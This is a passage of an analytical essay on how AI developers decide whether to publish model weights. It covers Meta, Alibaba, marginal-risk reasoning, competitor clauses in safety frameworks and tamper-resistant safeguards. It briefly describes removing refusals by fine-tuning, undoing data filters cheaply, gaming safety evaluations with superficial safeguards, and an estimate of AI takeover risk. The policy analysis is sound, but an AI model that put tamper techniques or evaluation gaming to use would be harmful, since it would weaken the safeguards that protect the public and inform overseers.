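Muse Spark was clearly ahead only on chemical threats, although Wang singled out biology. If Meta had considered only marginal risk, it could have argued that publishing the weights would add little biological risk. Either Meta applied a stricter standard based on absolute risk, or it had other reasons for withholding the weights.

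Zuckerberg returned to open weights on 10 August, four months after the launch, when Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of small models that run on a laptop, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, the essay Zuckerberg published with the announcement repeated the argument against concentrated power but put more weight on China. "Our goal should be for American open source models to be the best globally", Zuckerberg wrote, and he asked the US government to remove obstacles for American developers. Nolan suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to reassure investors.

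Meta did not extend the promise to every model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would open the weights. On 15 October it published Muse Spark Open, apparently the promised version of 1.2. It kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed, and Wang said that, for security and performance reasons, Meta generally did not open its most advanced technology.

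Meta withheld Muse Spark in April, but in August it promised to open a successor. Safety work may partly explain the change. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and reported that the model met its thresholds for release. But Meta didn't explain in the launch post why this version could do without the user monitoring that the earlier one had needed. Another possible explanation is that stronger Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had lowered the marginal risk of release. Those models had also strengthened the commercial and political case for an American alternative, which was the reason Zuckerberg emphasised.

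The order of events favours the competition view. Meta announced the open release more than two months in advance, and on release day it was still promising a full evaluation report "soon". However, it may have finished the important tests before August, or been prepared to cancel the release if they went badly.

### Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max closed

Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, moved in the opposite direction. In August 2026 it published the weights of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. On 16 November it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, without them (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Customers can use Qwen4-Max only through Alibaba's cloud service and apps. The company plans to publish the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models, according to TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*.

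Qwen3.8-Max was the first of Alibaba's Max models with public weights, according to a Korean summary of its launch, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Withholding the weights of Qwen4-Max was therefore a smaller reversal than it looks, because Alibaba was returning to its earlier practice after publishing one flagship. The Qwen4-Max announcement did not mention publishing the weights, so it gave no reason for withholding them.

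A commercial explanation fits the facts well. Alibaba runs a cloud business, and if Qwen4-Max had been open, other clouds could have hosted it and competed with Alibaba. Rivals could also have studied the three parts of the model's architecture that Alibaba's engineers had redesigned. On Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67, and a company can profit more from such a saving if competitors can't offer the same model.

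Safety is a weaker explanation for Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max's weights. Alibaba said it had removed training data meant to boost attack skills, kept data on finding and fixing software flaws, and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These steps would make publishing safer, so they can't explain the decision. Qwen4-Max was also not clearly ahead of open models. It scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days earlier. Alibaba may have had a worrying private test result, but it did not cite one.

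If Alibaba kept the weights closed for commercial reasons, competition can favour closed weights too. Alibaba apparently expected enough customers to pay even though strong rival models were free.

### What launch documents cite

Developers' launch documents show which reasons they gave publicly. News summaries are less useful for this because a reporter may leave out a developer's safety claim. The table compares the reasons OpenAI and Meta gave for three models.

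| Decision | Capability tests | Comparison with rivals' models | Tamper resistance | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025: weights published | Yes, including malicious fine-tuning | Yes, as evidence of low added risk | No; OpenAI showed that refusals could be removed | Altman praised an American open stack |
| Muse Spark, April 2026: weights withheld | Yes, for use in Meta's own service | On performance | No | Only through claims about performance |
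| Muse Spark Open, October 2026: weights published | Yes; Meta said it met the thresholds | On performance | No; Meta cited extra safety training | Presented as the most capable US open model |

Both companies cited capability tests whether or not they published the weights. Neither claimed that its safeguards would survive retraining. Meta did not need to make that claim for Muse Spark, because the weights stayed on its servers. Omitting it was a serious problem for Muse Spark Open, because Meta encouraged users to fine-tune the model and recommended software for doing so. Two Apple desktop computers are enough to run the model, so hardware requirements would not stop many attackers either.

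Meta's claim to have the best American open-weight model may attract developers, but unlike OpenAI's comparisons, it provides no information about marginal risk.

### How safety evidence can matter anyway

Defenders of safety testing can accept most of this view. A company may want an open model for commercial reasons and still use safety tests to decide which model to publish, when, and in what form.

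OpenAI's early history supports the view that safety claims can affect releases. In 2019 it worried that people might use GPT-2 for phishing emails and other abuse, so it released larger versions of the model in stages. OpenAI later wrote that it had seen no significant misuse and that this "gave us the confidence to openly release the full model weights". It seems to have timed the full release based on evidence about misuse. But OpenAI did not yet sell a language model and had less to lose by waiting, so the case is a poor guide to companies under competitive pressure.

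Meta's decisions in 2026 may be a better test. If Wang's explanation is right, safety findings kept Muse Spark closed in April and led to additional training before Meta published an open version 190 days later. Such a delay can reduce harm. At the illustrative rate Commey uses for sophisticated attackers, about 39% would find a substitute within 190 days, so the eventual release would give that group little they didn't already have.

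The extra training counts for less because Meta gave no evidence that it resists tampering. A company could add such training mainly to make a release easier to defend, and it would still be classed as a safety result changing the form of the release.

Meta has promised a stronger check. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), its independent board will be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. If the board blocked a release that Meta's executives wanted, safety evidence would clearly have overridden the business case.

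### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Companies choose the reasons they give to suit the audience. In his August essay, Zuckerberg asked Washington for support, so it made sense to emphasise China. A safety report is for readers who want to know about risks, so its authors have little reason to discuss market share. A count of the reasons given in such documents would therefore partly measure which kinds of document companies publish.

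Safety arguments also tend to match the interests of those who make them. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, has said that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", and his company sells the chips that run them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and his company sells access to closed models. Both men may be sincere, and a financial interest does not make either of them wrong.

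Commercial explanations can mislead too. An executive who talks about beating China may be trying to win over politicians or investors after a safety team has already approved the release. A company may also have a safety reason that it does not state. Meta did not explain in its launch post for Muse Spark why it kept the weights closed, but its researchers had found a serious biological risk.

Decisions in which the safer choice is the less profitable one are more informative. Meta's decision about Muse Spark is fairly close to such a case. Meta kept the weights private even though it had little revenue to lose by opening them and a reputation for openness to protect. But it also had a commercial reason to do so, because it had just spent heavily on a new laboratory and wanted a distinctive assistant for its apps.

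## The view that only added risk counts

Publishing a dangerous model adds little danger if people who want to do harm can already get the same help elsewhere. Supporters of this argument judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds, and give less weight to absolute risk, which covers everything the model could help someone do. Safety evidence matters to this judgment because a developer has to measure the marginal risk. A rival can lower that risk by publishing a comparable model first.

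### From naming the threat to stating uncertainty

The main source for this argument is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 25 researchers from universities, non-profits and technology companies. It adapts a method from computer security into six steps for assessing open-weight models. One of its examples is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. The US Commerce Department also used the idea of marginal, or added, risk in its 2024 report on open weights.

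1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In the example, the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it fails, and free kits for testing break-ins. They also had a built-in advantage, since an attacker needs one working flaw and a defender has to cover them all.
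3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, scan their own software, and pay outsiders who report problems.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. They also doubted that closed services could reliably stop it, because looking for flaws is ordinary security work and a company can't easily tell good customers from bad ones.
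5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Language models can extend fuzzing to more code, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that stronger models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

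The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was low, but the method does not always favour publication. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because users can fine-tune an open image model on a particular person and run it on a laptop, and because such images had already harmed people.

The conclusion about vulnerability detection applied to the models of early 2024, and its sixth step is now much less convincing. OpenAI's closed model Astra can now find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and open models are months behind closed ones at hacking. A repeat of the analysis would need new evidence from the fourth step onwards. Some of that evidence would still favour open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems, hosted models refused to help. They failed at the task the paper had described, telling good users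 from bad, and Hugging Face used an open-weight model for the analysis instead.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. This helps explain why researchers disagreed so sharply. Two groups could both be right if one showed that a model gave accurate information about dangerous pathogens and the other showed that the same information was already online.

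The method was not offered as a complete rule for releases. It doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks, it covers only known kinds of misuse, and it can't make developers coordinate.

### How a rival's release changes the result

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of dangerous capability. A developer has a policy of publishing a model only if it scores no more than 5 points above the best open-weight model. Its new model scores 58, which is 8 points above, so the developer keeps it closed. A rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 54. The developer's model is now only 4 points above the best open-weight model, so the policy allows publication, although nothing about the model or its safeguards has changed.

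The developer still used safety evidence here. It had to test both models to apply its policy, and a bad enough result would have stopped it from publishing. But how bad the result had to be depended on what its rival had released. In the decision rule, the rival's release lowered *R*, the expected harm that publication adds.

OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning for gpt-oss, citing Chinese models that came out during its testing. Wallace and colleagues explain that they emphasized comparisons with existing technology more than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do little after publishing the weights. That limitation could also be a reason to worry more about total risk, since a developer that can never withdraw a model is helping to make that risk permanent.

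Supporters can reply that the changed verdict is correct, because withholding a model that attackers can quickly replace protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. This is right when attackers would switch to the rival's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), identifies three conditions for that. Attackers must know that the rival's model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination. A famous company's model could therefore add risk even if an obscure company's model has the same score.

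### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published AI safety frameworks like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors.

OpenAI's framework has the clearest clause. The company added it in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to it at the time. The clause covers the case in which another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires of itself, on these conditions:

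- It rigorously confirms that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages severe risks (OpenAI, 2026), and in September it applied the framework to Astra. The clause may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

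OpenAI would find the last condition hard to meet for an open-weight release. Attackers can remove refusals from both its model and its rival's, so OpenAI would need a safeguard that survives in the weights, such as data filtering, to be more protective in practice. The clause is easier to use for a hosted product, where OpenAI could relax some filters and still have more than a rival that had published its weights.

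Four other companies had related provisions in October 2025. Google DeepMind's provision explicitly allows weaker protection, while the other three make the comparison part of how they rate a model's risk.

| Company | What the framework provides | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The company may lower its recommended security against theft of the weights | The model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security, or the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks |
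| Meta | A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without it | Always |
| Microsoft | The company considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | Always |
| Amazon | The company looks for material help beyond public research and existing tools | Always, though the framework does not make clear whether rival models count as tools |

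Meta's definition is very permissive if read literally. When two companies have published equally capable models, a criminal could use either one, so neither is essential and therefore neither is "critical".

Anthropic used to have a clause like OpenAI's. In its October 2024 policy, the company said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little risk. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July instead makes its strictest commitments depend on competitors. Those commitments cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's own researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

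If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay as needed to match its competitors if all those with such models can make strong safety arguments. If a competitor has a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

The policy contains no firm commitment to delay when a competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards. The old clause let Anthropic lower a fixed requirement in that situation, whereas under the new policy the requirement doesn't apply. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic sells access to closed models,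 so the policy doesn't govern weight releases, but Anthropic justifies it with the same argument used for marginal risk, that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

### Ten small steps

A limit on what each release may add does not limit what all the releases add together. Suppose the open frontier stands at 40 points, and every developer follows the rule that a release may add no more than 5. If several companies then make ten releases that each add 3 points, every release follows the rule, but the frontier rises to 70.

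| Release | Open frontier before | Open frontier after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 43 | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| Seventh | 58 | 61 | 3 | 21 |
| Tenth | 67 | 70 | 3 | 30 |

All ten releases pass, and the frontier rises from 40 to 70. A single model that made the same jump would have failed by a wide margin, although attackers would end up with the same capability. If serious danger begins at 60, the seventh release passes that threshold, but its developer can truthfully report that it added no more than each of the previous six did.

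Wallace and colleagues warned about this pattern in their gpt-oss paper. They wanted developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, to avoid a series of releases that "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without a clear jump in any one release.

Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of the gpt-oss tests had margins of error several percentage points wide, so ten developers in turn could each honestly report that a 3-point advance over the last model was indistinguishable from none, even though the advances would add up to 30 points.

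Defenders of marginal risk can reasonably reply that one company controls only its own 3 points. If the third company in the series had refused to publish, the fourth would probably have published anyway, and the frontier would have reached nearly the same place a little later. The accumulation is a coordination failure, which governments or an agreement among developers would have to solve.

This reply leaves out one effect of a release. A developer following the rule could at first publish a model that scored up to 45, but after the first release the limit is 48. The first developer has added 3 points of capability and also raised the limit for every later developer by 3 points, and the usual test counts only the added capability. The omission matters most when other companies follow similar rules and would otherwise have waited, and matters little if they would publish regardless of what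 the rule allowed.

Defences can also improve between releases. If hospitals, software companies and laboratories become better protected as quickly as models become more dangerous, the rise from 40 to 70 may do little harm. The fifth step of the method by Kapoor and colleagues covers this, but developers would have to repeat that step for each release, and comparing two models' test scores can't show whether defences have kept up.

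Other industries use relative standards that do not drift downward. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Under this principle the standard cannot fall, as it can when an AI model is compared with its least protected rival. The closest parallel to the AI companies' reasoning is in biology. One more laboratory working on a virus that many already study adds relatively little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

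### Which models to compare with

A developer's choice of baseline can decide the result. The narrowest baseline includes only other open-weight models. A broader one also includes closed models, on the grounds that attackers can use those too. If the best open-weight model scores 50, the best public closed model scores 65 and the new open-weight model scores 60, the new model exceeds the narrow baseline but not the broader one.

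| Baseline | Baseline score | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | 50 | 10 |
| Best closed model, ignoring its safeguards | 65 | 0 |
| What attackers can get from the closed model despite its safeguards | 53 | 7 |

With a limit of 5 points, the new model passes only on the second baseline, which is hard to defend because it assumes that filters, monitoring and bans achieve nothing. The first baseline assumes that they work perfectly, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against taking the safety of closed models for granted, since users get around their safeguards. The third baseline is the most accurate in principle, but it requires a good estimate of how often attackers succeed. If attackers could get 58 points' worth of help from the closed model, the new model would add only 2 and would pass.

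Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with both open and closed models. In biology, they ran a version of o3 that complied with every request, to put an upper limit on what attackers could get by tricking the public version or splitting a dangerous question into harmless parts. The choice of baseline made only a modest difference, because gpt-oss was close to both. It would matter far more for a company that wanted to publish a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2, because publishing it would considerably increase what open models can do but add nothing to what public closed models can do.

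A developer can also use a fixed date as its baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contrasts such historical standards with assessments of marginal risk. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons uses a fixed date, comparing the help a model gives with the help available in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents the drift in the ten-release example, because the second release would have brought the total increase since the start to 6 points and failed. However, it would also have stopped the eight releases after that, even if attackers could already get equivalent help from a company that ignored the rule. A fixed baseline therefore works best when all serious competitors accept it.

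### Why fair comparison is difficult

A developer with a sensible baseline still has to measure its rivals' models, and companies find it hard to measure even their own. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections as a precaution, because it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold for them. Rivals' published scores may come from different tests or exaggerate performance. Zhang adds that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

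If a developer overestimates the risk from a rival's model, it will underestimate the risk its own model adds and may publish something it should have withheld. A company that wants to publish has an incentive to make this mistake, and outsiders would struggle to notice it.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but lacked the capacity to do the same with every rival model, so its comparisons erred toward overstating the added risk. To estimate how much a browser might help DeepSeek R1, its researchers tested a Perplexity search product that appeared to use R1, a reasonable but rough substitute. They also acknowledged that test scores miss other differences between models, such as how easy they are to fine-tune and how often they hallucinate.

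Open-weight rivals are easier to assess than closed ones, which supports the argument. Anyone can download the rival's model, remove its refusals and run the same tests on it. Many of the difficulties Williams and colleagues describe arise because a closed developer keeps its safeguards secret, so they don't apply when the weights are public. A developer with OpenAI's resources could run malicious fine-tuning on each major open model at a small cost compared with training a frontier model.

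Better capability tests would still miss some risks, because they measure help with deliberate misuse. Williams and colleagues point out that accidental harms, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of suicide, tend to grow with the number of users. A second carelessly built model that reaches a million new people can do as much of this harm as the first, even if it is no more capable.

### Greenblatt's weighing of costs and benefits

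The method by Kapoor and colleagues does not specify how much added risk a release's benefits could justify. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considered this question for models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, he estimated that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, but he still thought the benefits probably outweighed the harms.

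Most of the expected deaths in Greenblatt's estimate come from a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thought open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his higher total requires a larger increase or deadlier outbreaks. He stressed that the figure was very uncertain and depended on how many competent bioterrorists there are and whether early attacks would inspire others.

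He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights, such as economic growth, were that large. His case depends instead on open weights lowering the risk that far more powerful AI systems will later escape human control. Researchers outside AI companies can study open-weight models in ways that closed services don't allow, and capable public models make society more aware of what AI can do.

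Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and put expected deaths from takeover and other AI risks at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Open models would offset a year of bioweapon deaths if they reduced this toll by about one part in 16,000. Someone who put the expected toll at 0.1% of humanity would need a reduction of more than 1% for each year of deaths, which is much harder to believe. The conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous a person thinks later AI will be. Greenblatt also did not try to justify in full how much open models would help.

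Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths is relative to a world in which nobody publishes such a model and closed models have good safeguards. Once one company has published, a second release causes far fewer additional deaths. It also adds little research benefit, since outside researchers already have a dangerous model to study. His figures therefore apply to the first release above the threshold, and much less to later ones.

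Despite his conclusion, he called such a release "unilateral and aggressive" unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision, and said he would not campaign for it. He wanted developers to test for the danger and filter virology data from training, which he guessed might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. He also wanted companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

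Greenblatt expected open weights to become harmful on balance once models could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. He was less confident about models that could speed up the development of new biological weapons, but thought the same was likely for them. Misuse would be more dangerous at that point, and open models could hasten the loss of control that he hoped they would help prevent. Giving safety researchers better access to closed models would also weaken the case for open weights, because it would provide much of the benefit without the deaths from open release.

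Greenblatt was not persuaded that people worried about a series of small steps should resist an early release to set a precedent for later ones. He thought campaigners would use political capital fighting releases that might do more good than harm, for a doubtful advantage later. He preferred to press companies to keep their existing promises. If a company wanted to weaken its policy on such models, he thought it should make a clear public case that admitted the real downsides.

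## The view that tamper-resistance claims widen release

Greenblatt wanted developers to filter virology out of their training data so that open releases would be less deadly. The same filtering could persuade a cautious company to publish a model it would otherwise have kept closed. Filtering would then make each published model safer but also increase the number of published models. This increase, called the licensing effect, could raise total harm even if the filtering works as described.

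### From a test result to a download

A company might keep a new model's weights private because the model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and someone who downloaded them could train away its refusals. A tamper-resistance result could change that decision in four steps.

1. The company's researchers build a safeguard into the weights, try to undo it by retraining the model, and report that the dangerous ability did not return.
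2. The executive or official who opposed publication accepts the result as an answer to the main objection.
3. The company publishes the weights.
4. Downloaders get the model's general abilities, such as programming, planning and scientific reasoning, along with whatever remains of the protected one.

The fourth step happens even when the safeguard is excellent, because researchers design safeguards to leave the model's other abilities intact. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured this in models that learn patterns in protein sequences. They trained some models on all the available proteins and others on data without viral proteins, then tested how well each predicted the effects of mutations. Increasing the size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved the filtered models about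 99% as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only about 36% as much on viral proteins.

A company that wants to publish a useful model would welcome that result. But the filter limits only what the model can do with viral proteins, and the researchers removed even that limit with less than $80 of computing.

### Safer access as the purpose of the research

Many people who work on tamper resistance want it to make open releases possible. Casper and colleagues write of open models that technical safeguards will be "key to capturing their benefits and minimizing their risks". On this view, a release that happens because of a good safeguard is a success, since researchers can study the model, businesses can adapt it, and fewer people depend on a handful of companies.

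OpenAI's gpt-oss study ends with a similar argument. Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High level of dangerous capability. They thought continuing to release models safely would probably require new approaches, such as "methods to prevent users from tuning the model towards certain tasks". They also called for investment in making society more resilient to biological and cyber threats. A method that reliably stopped harmful tuning could let OpenAI publish a High model without breaking its own policy.

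*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) gives the view of Thinking Machines, which makes the Inkling models and has recently published weights. The company wants to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. It is studying whether changing the training data or training a model further can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, though it calls this an open research question. It also expects it could later publish a model it holds back today, because defences improve and new evidence arrives.

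Supporters count the spread of general ability as a benefit, but the size of that benefit is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models and relied on figures for related activities. One was a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy. That estimate covers far more than AI, so it doesn't measure the value of one additional model.

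### Wider spread on a claim that may fail

Critics assess the same release differently because a safeguard against biological misuse does nothing about hacking or fraud, and a more capable open model may help with both. The model's general reasoning ability also makes the knowledge it lacks easier to use once an attacker finds that knowledge elsewhere. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what someone can do with downloaded weights without the developer's knowledge, including combining the model with other models and building it into an agent that can use tools.

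The other objection is that researchers can test a safeguard only against the attacks they know and have the resources to run, while downloaders can keep trying new ones for years. If, two years after publication, somebody finds an attack that needs few resources, the developer can withdraw its claim, but people who downloaded the weights will still have them.

Casper and colleagues warn that without common methods for testing open models under attack, companies have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. That incentive is stronger when a good result would permit a release that the company already wants for commercial reasons. The company could choose a mild attack and truthfully report that the safeguard survived.

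These objections imply that a developer should treat a new safeguard as a reason to publish only when the evidence is strong enough to support a permanent decision. They don't imply that researchers should stop working on tamper resistance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* supports that research while accepting that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights are published, even with safeguards.

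### Proposals that tie openness to safeguards

Several proposals would make the licensing effect an explicit rule. Özcan and colleagues want developers to sort models into tiers, with openness "in proportion to demonstrated safety". For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, they suggest letting only approved researchers download the weights, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank restrict access. Others could use the model in a controlled environment without downloading it.

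The boundaries could move as safeguards improve. Özcan and colleagues want developers to invest in tamper-resistant training, unlearning (which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model), and locking a model's parameters so that only approved users can modify it. They suggest that better ways of tracing copies could eventually allow the release of more capable models. In a shorter essay, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose that an assessment should either establish that a model is safe to publish or identify the additional safeguards that would make it so.

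They also ask whether some future models will be too capable for any safe form of open release. The MAIAM proposal holds that some will be. It keeps weights open in its two lower tiers, where the benefits are expected to outweigh the risks, and closed in its top tier. Under this proposal, a tamper-resistance result could not justify releasing a top-tier model's weights.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek adopted a policy that sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company assesses cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control separately, and tests every open-weight candidate without the filters used in its hosted service. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the policy's three levels.

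| Level | The model's position in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | The ordinary risk assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier reference models | An analysis of how close the model is to the company's red lines, strict mitigations, and approval by its ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
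| L3 | At or above the frontier reference models | An analysis showing a safety margin below the red lines, which the company records internally |

At L2, DeepSeek gives priority to mitigations that still work after release, which favours safeguards in the weights over external filters. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Under this procedure, a model could fail, have a dangerous ability removed and then pass, which is the licensing effect.

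Competition can make the procedure unnecessary, because DeepSeek sets the boundary between L1 and L2 by the strongest open-weight reference model. If a rival publishes a better one, an L2 model may become L1 without any new safeguard. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, also doubts that companies will strictly keep promises they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The members of DeepSeek's committee that 程 lists all come from the company's own teams, including product and operations.

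### The net effect with ten models

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how a working safeguard can reduce or increase total harm. Nobody has measured these quantities for real releases.

Suppose developers have ten models, each of which would do 10 units of harm if published without protection. A new safeguard halves the harm from any model that uses it. Developers publish six of the models with or without the safeguard, publish two only because of it, and keep two closed either way.

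The safeguard prevents 5 units of harm from each of the six models that developers would have published anyway, or 30 in total. The two additional releases each cause 5 units of harm, or 10 in total, so overall harm falls by 20. If developers would have published only two models anyway and the safeguard leads them to publish six more, it prevents 10 units of harm but the additional releases cause 30, so overall harm rises by 20.

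| | Six published anyway, two because of the safeguard | Two published anyway, six because of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the safeguard did not exist | 60 | 20 |
| Saved on models published anyway | 30 | 10 |
| Added by extra releases | 10 | 30 |
| Harm with the safeguard | 40 | 40 |

In both cases, developers publish eight protected models, which do 40 units of harm. Someone who looked only at the published models could not tell whether the safeguard had helped, because that depends on what developers would have done without it.

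### The break-even ratio

Let *a* be the number of models that developers would have published anyway and *b* the number they publish only because of the safeguard. Each would do *h* units of harm without protection, and the safeguard removes a share *t* of that harm. The safeguard saves *ath* on the first group and adds *b*(1 − *t*)*h* through the second. These amounts are equal when *at* = *b*(1 − *t*), which gives

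*a*/*b* = (1 − *t*)/*t*.

Harm falls if *a*/*b* is above this ratio and rises if it is below. A safeguard that removes half the harm (*t* = 0.5) breaks even when developers would have published one model anyway for each additional release. A safeguard that removes only a tenth of the harm needs nine such models per additional release to break even, while one that removes nine tenths needs only one for every nine additional releases.

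The same equation gives *t* = *b*/(*a* + *b*). A safeguard reduces harm if the share of harm it removes is larger than the share of published models that were released only because of it. In the first case above, two of the eight published models are additional, so the safeguard has to remove more than 25% of the harm. In the second case, six of the eight are additional, so it has to remove more than 75%.

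If competition determines nearly every release decision in advance, *b* is close to zero and even a weak safeguard is worth having. People who think safety claims rarely affect decisions therefore have little reason to fear the licensing effect. It is a greater concern if developers take safety evidence seriously, because a misleading result can then change what they publish.

### Where the simple calculation goes wrong

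The calculation assumes that the safeguard works as well as developers believe. If it is less durable, *b* still reflects their belief, but the harm is greater than calculated. Suppose developers publish the two additional models because they think *t* is 0.5, and attackers soon reduce it to 0.1. The safeguard then prevents 6 units of harm from the six models that would have been published anyway, but the two additional models do 18 units of harm. Total harm rises by 12 units instead of falling by 20.

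It also treats all ten models as equally dangerous. Under the decision rule, developers withhold a model when the harm they expect outweighs the value of publishing, so the models they withhold until a safeguard is available are probably more dangerous than average. If the two additional models would each do 30 units of harm without the safeguard, they would each do 15 with it. Together they add 30 units, which cancels the savings.

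Another assumption is that every developer uses the safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that effective safeguards don't ensure safety by themselves, because developers differ in whether and how they apply them. A developer that would publish anyway has less reason to spend money on protection than one that needs it to get a release approved. If only two of the six developers adopt the safeguard, it saves 10 units instead of 30, and the two additional releases again cancel the benefit. Attackers can also choose the unprotected models, so the savings could be even smaller.

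The additional models may do less harm than the calculation suggests, because they add little risk if attackers already have a similar unprotected model. A safeguard may also bring forward by a year a release that would have happened anyway, in which case only the harm done during that year counts.

Publishing weights also spreads general abilities that the safeguard doesn't cover. The six models published anyway would spread these abilities with or without the safeguard, so only the additional releases matter. If each additional release does 4 further units of harm through these abilities, the net reduction in harm in the first case shrinks from 20 to 12, and the net increase in the second grows from 20 to 44.

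Supporters would count general ability as a benefit rather than a harm. If it brings 4 units of net benefit per additional model, the first case improves from a reduction of 20 to one of 28, and the second changes from 20 units worse to 4 units better. The two sides could therefore agree on how well a safeguard works and how many releases it causes but still disagree about whether those releases are good, and better tests of tamper resistance would not settle that disagreement.

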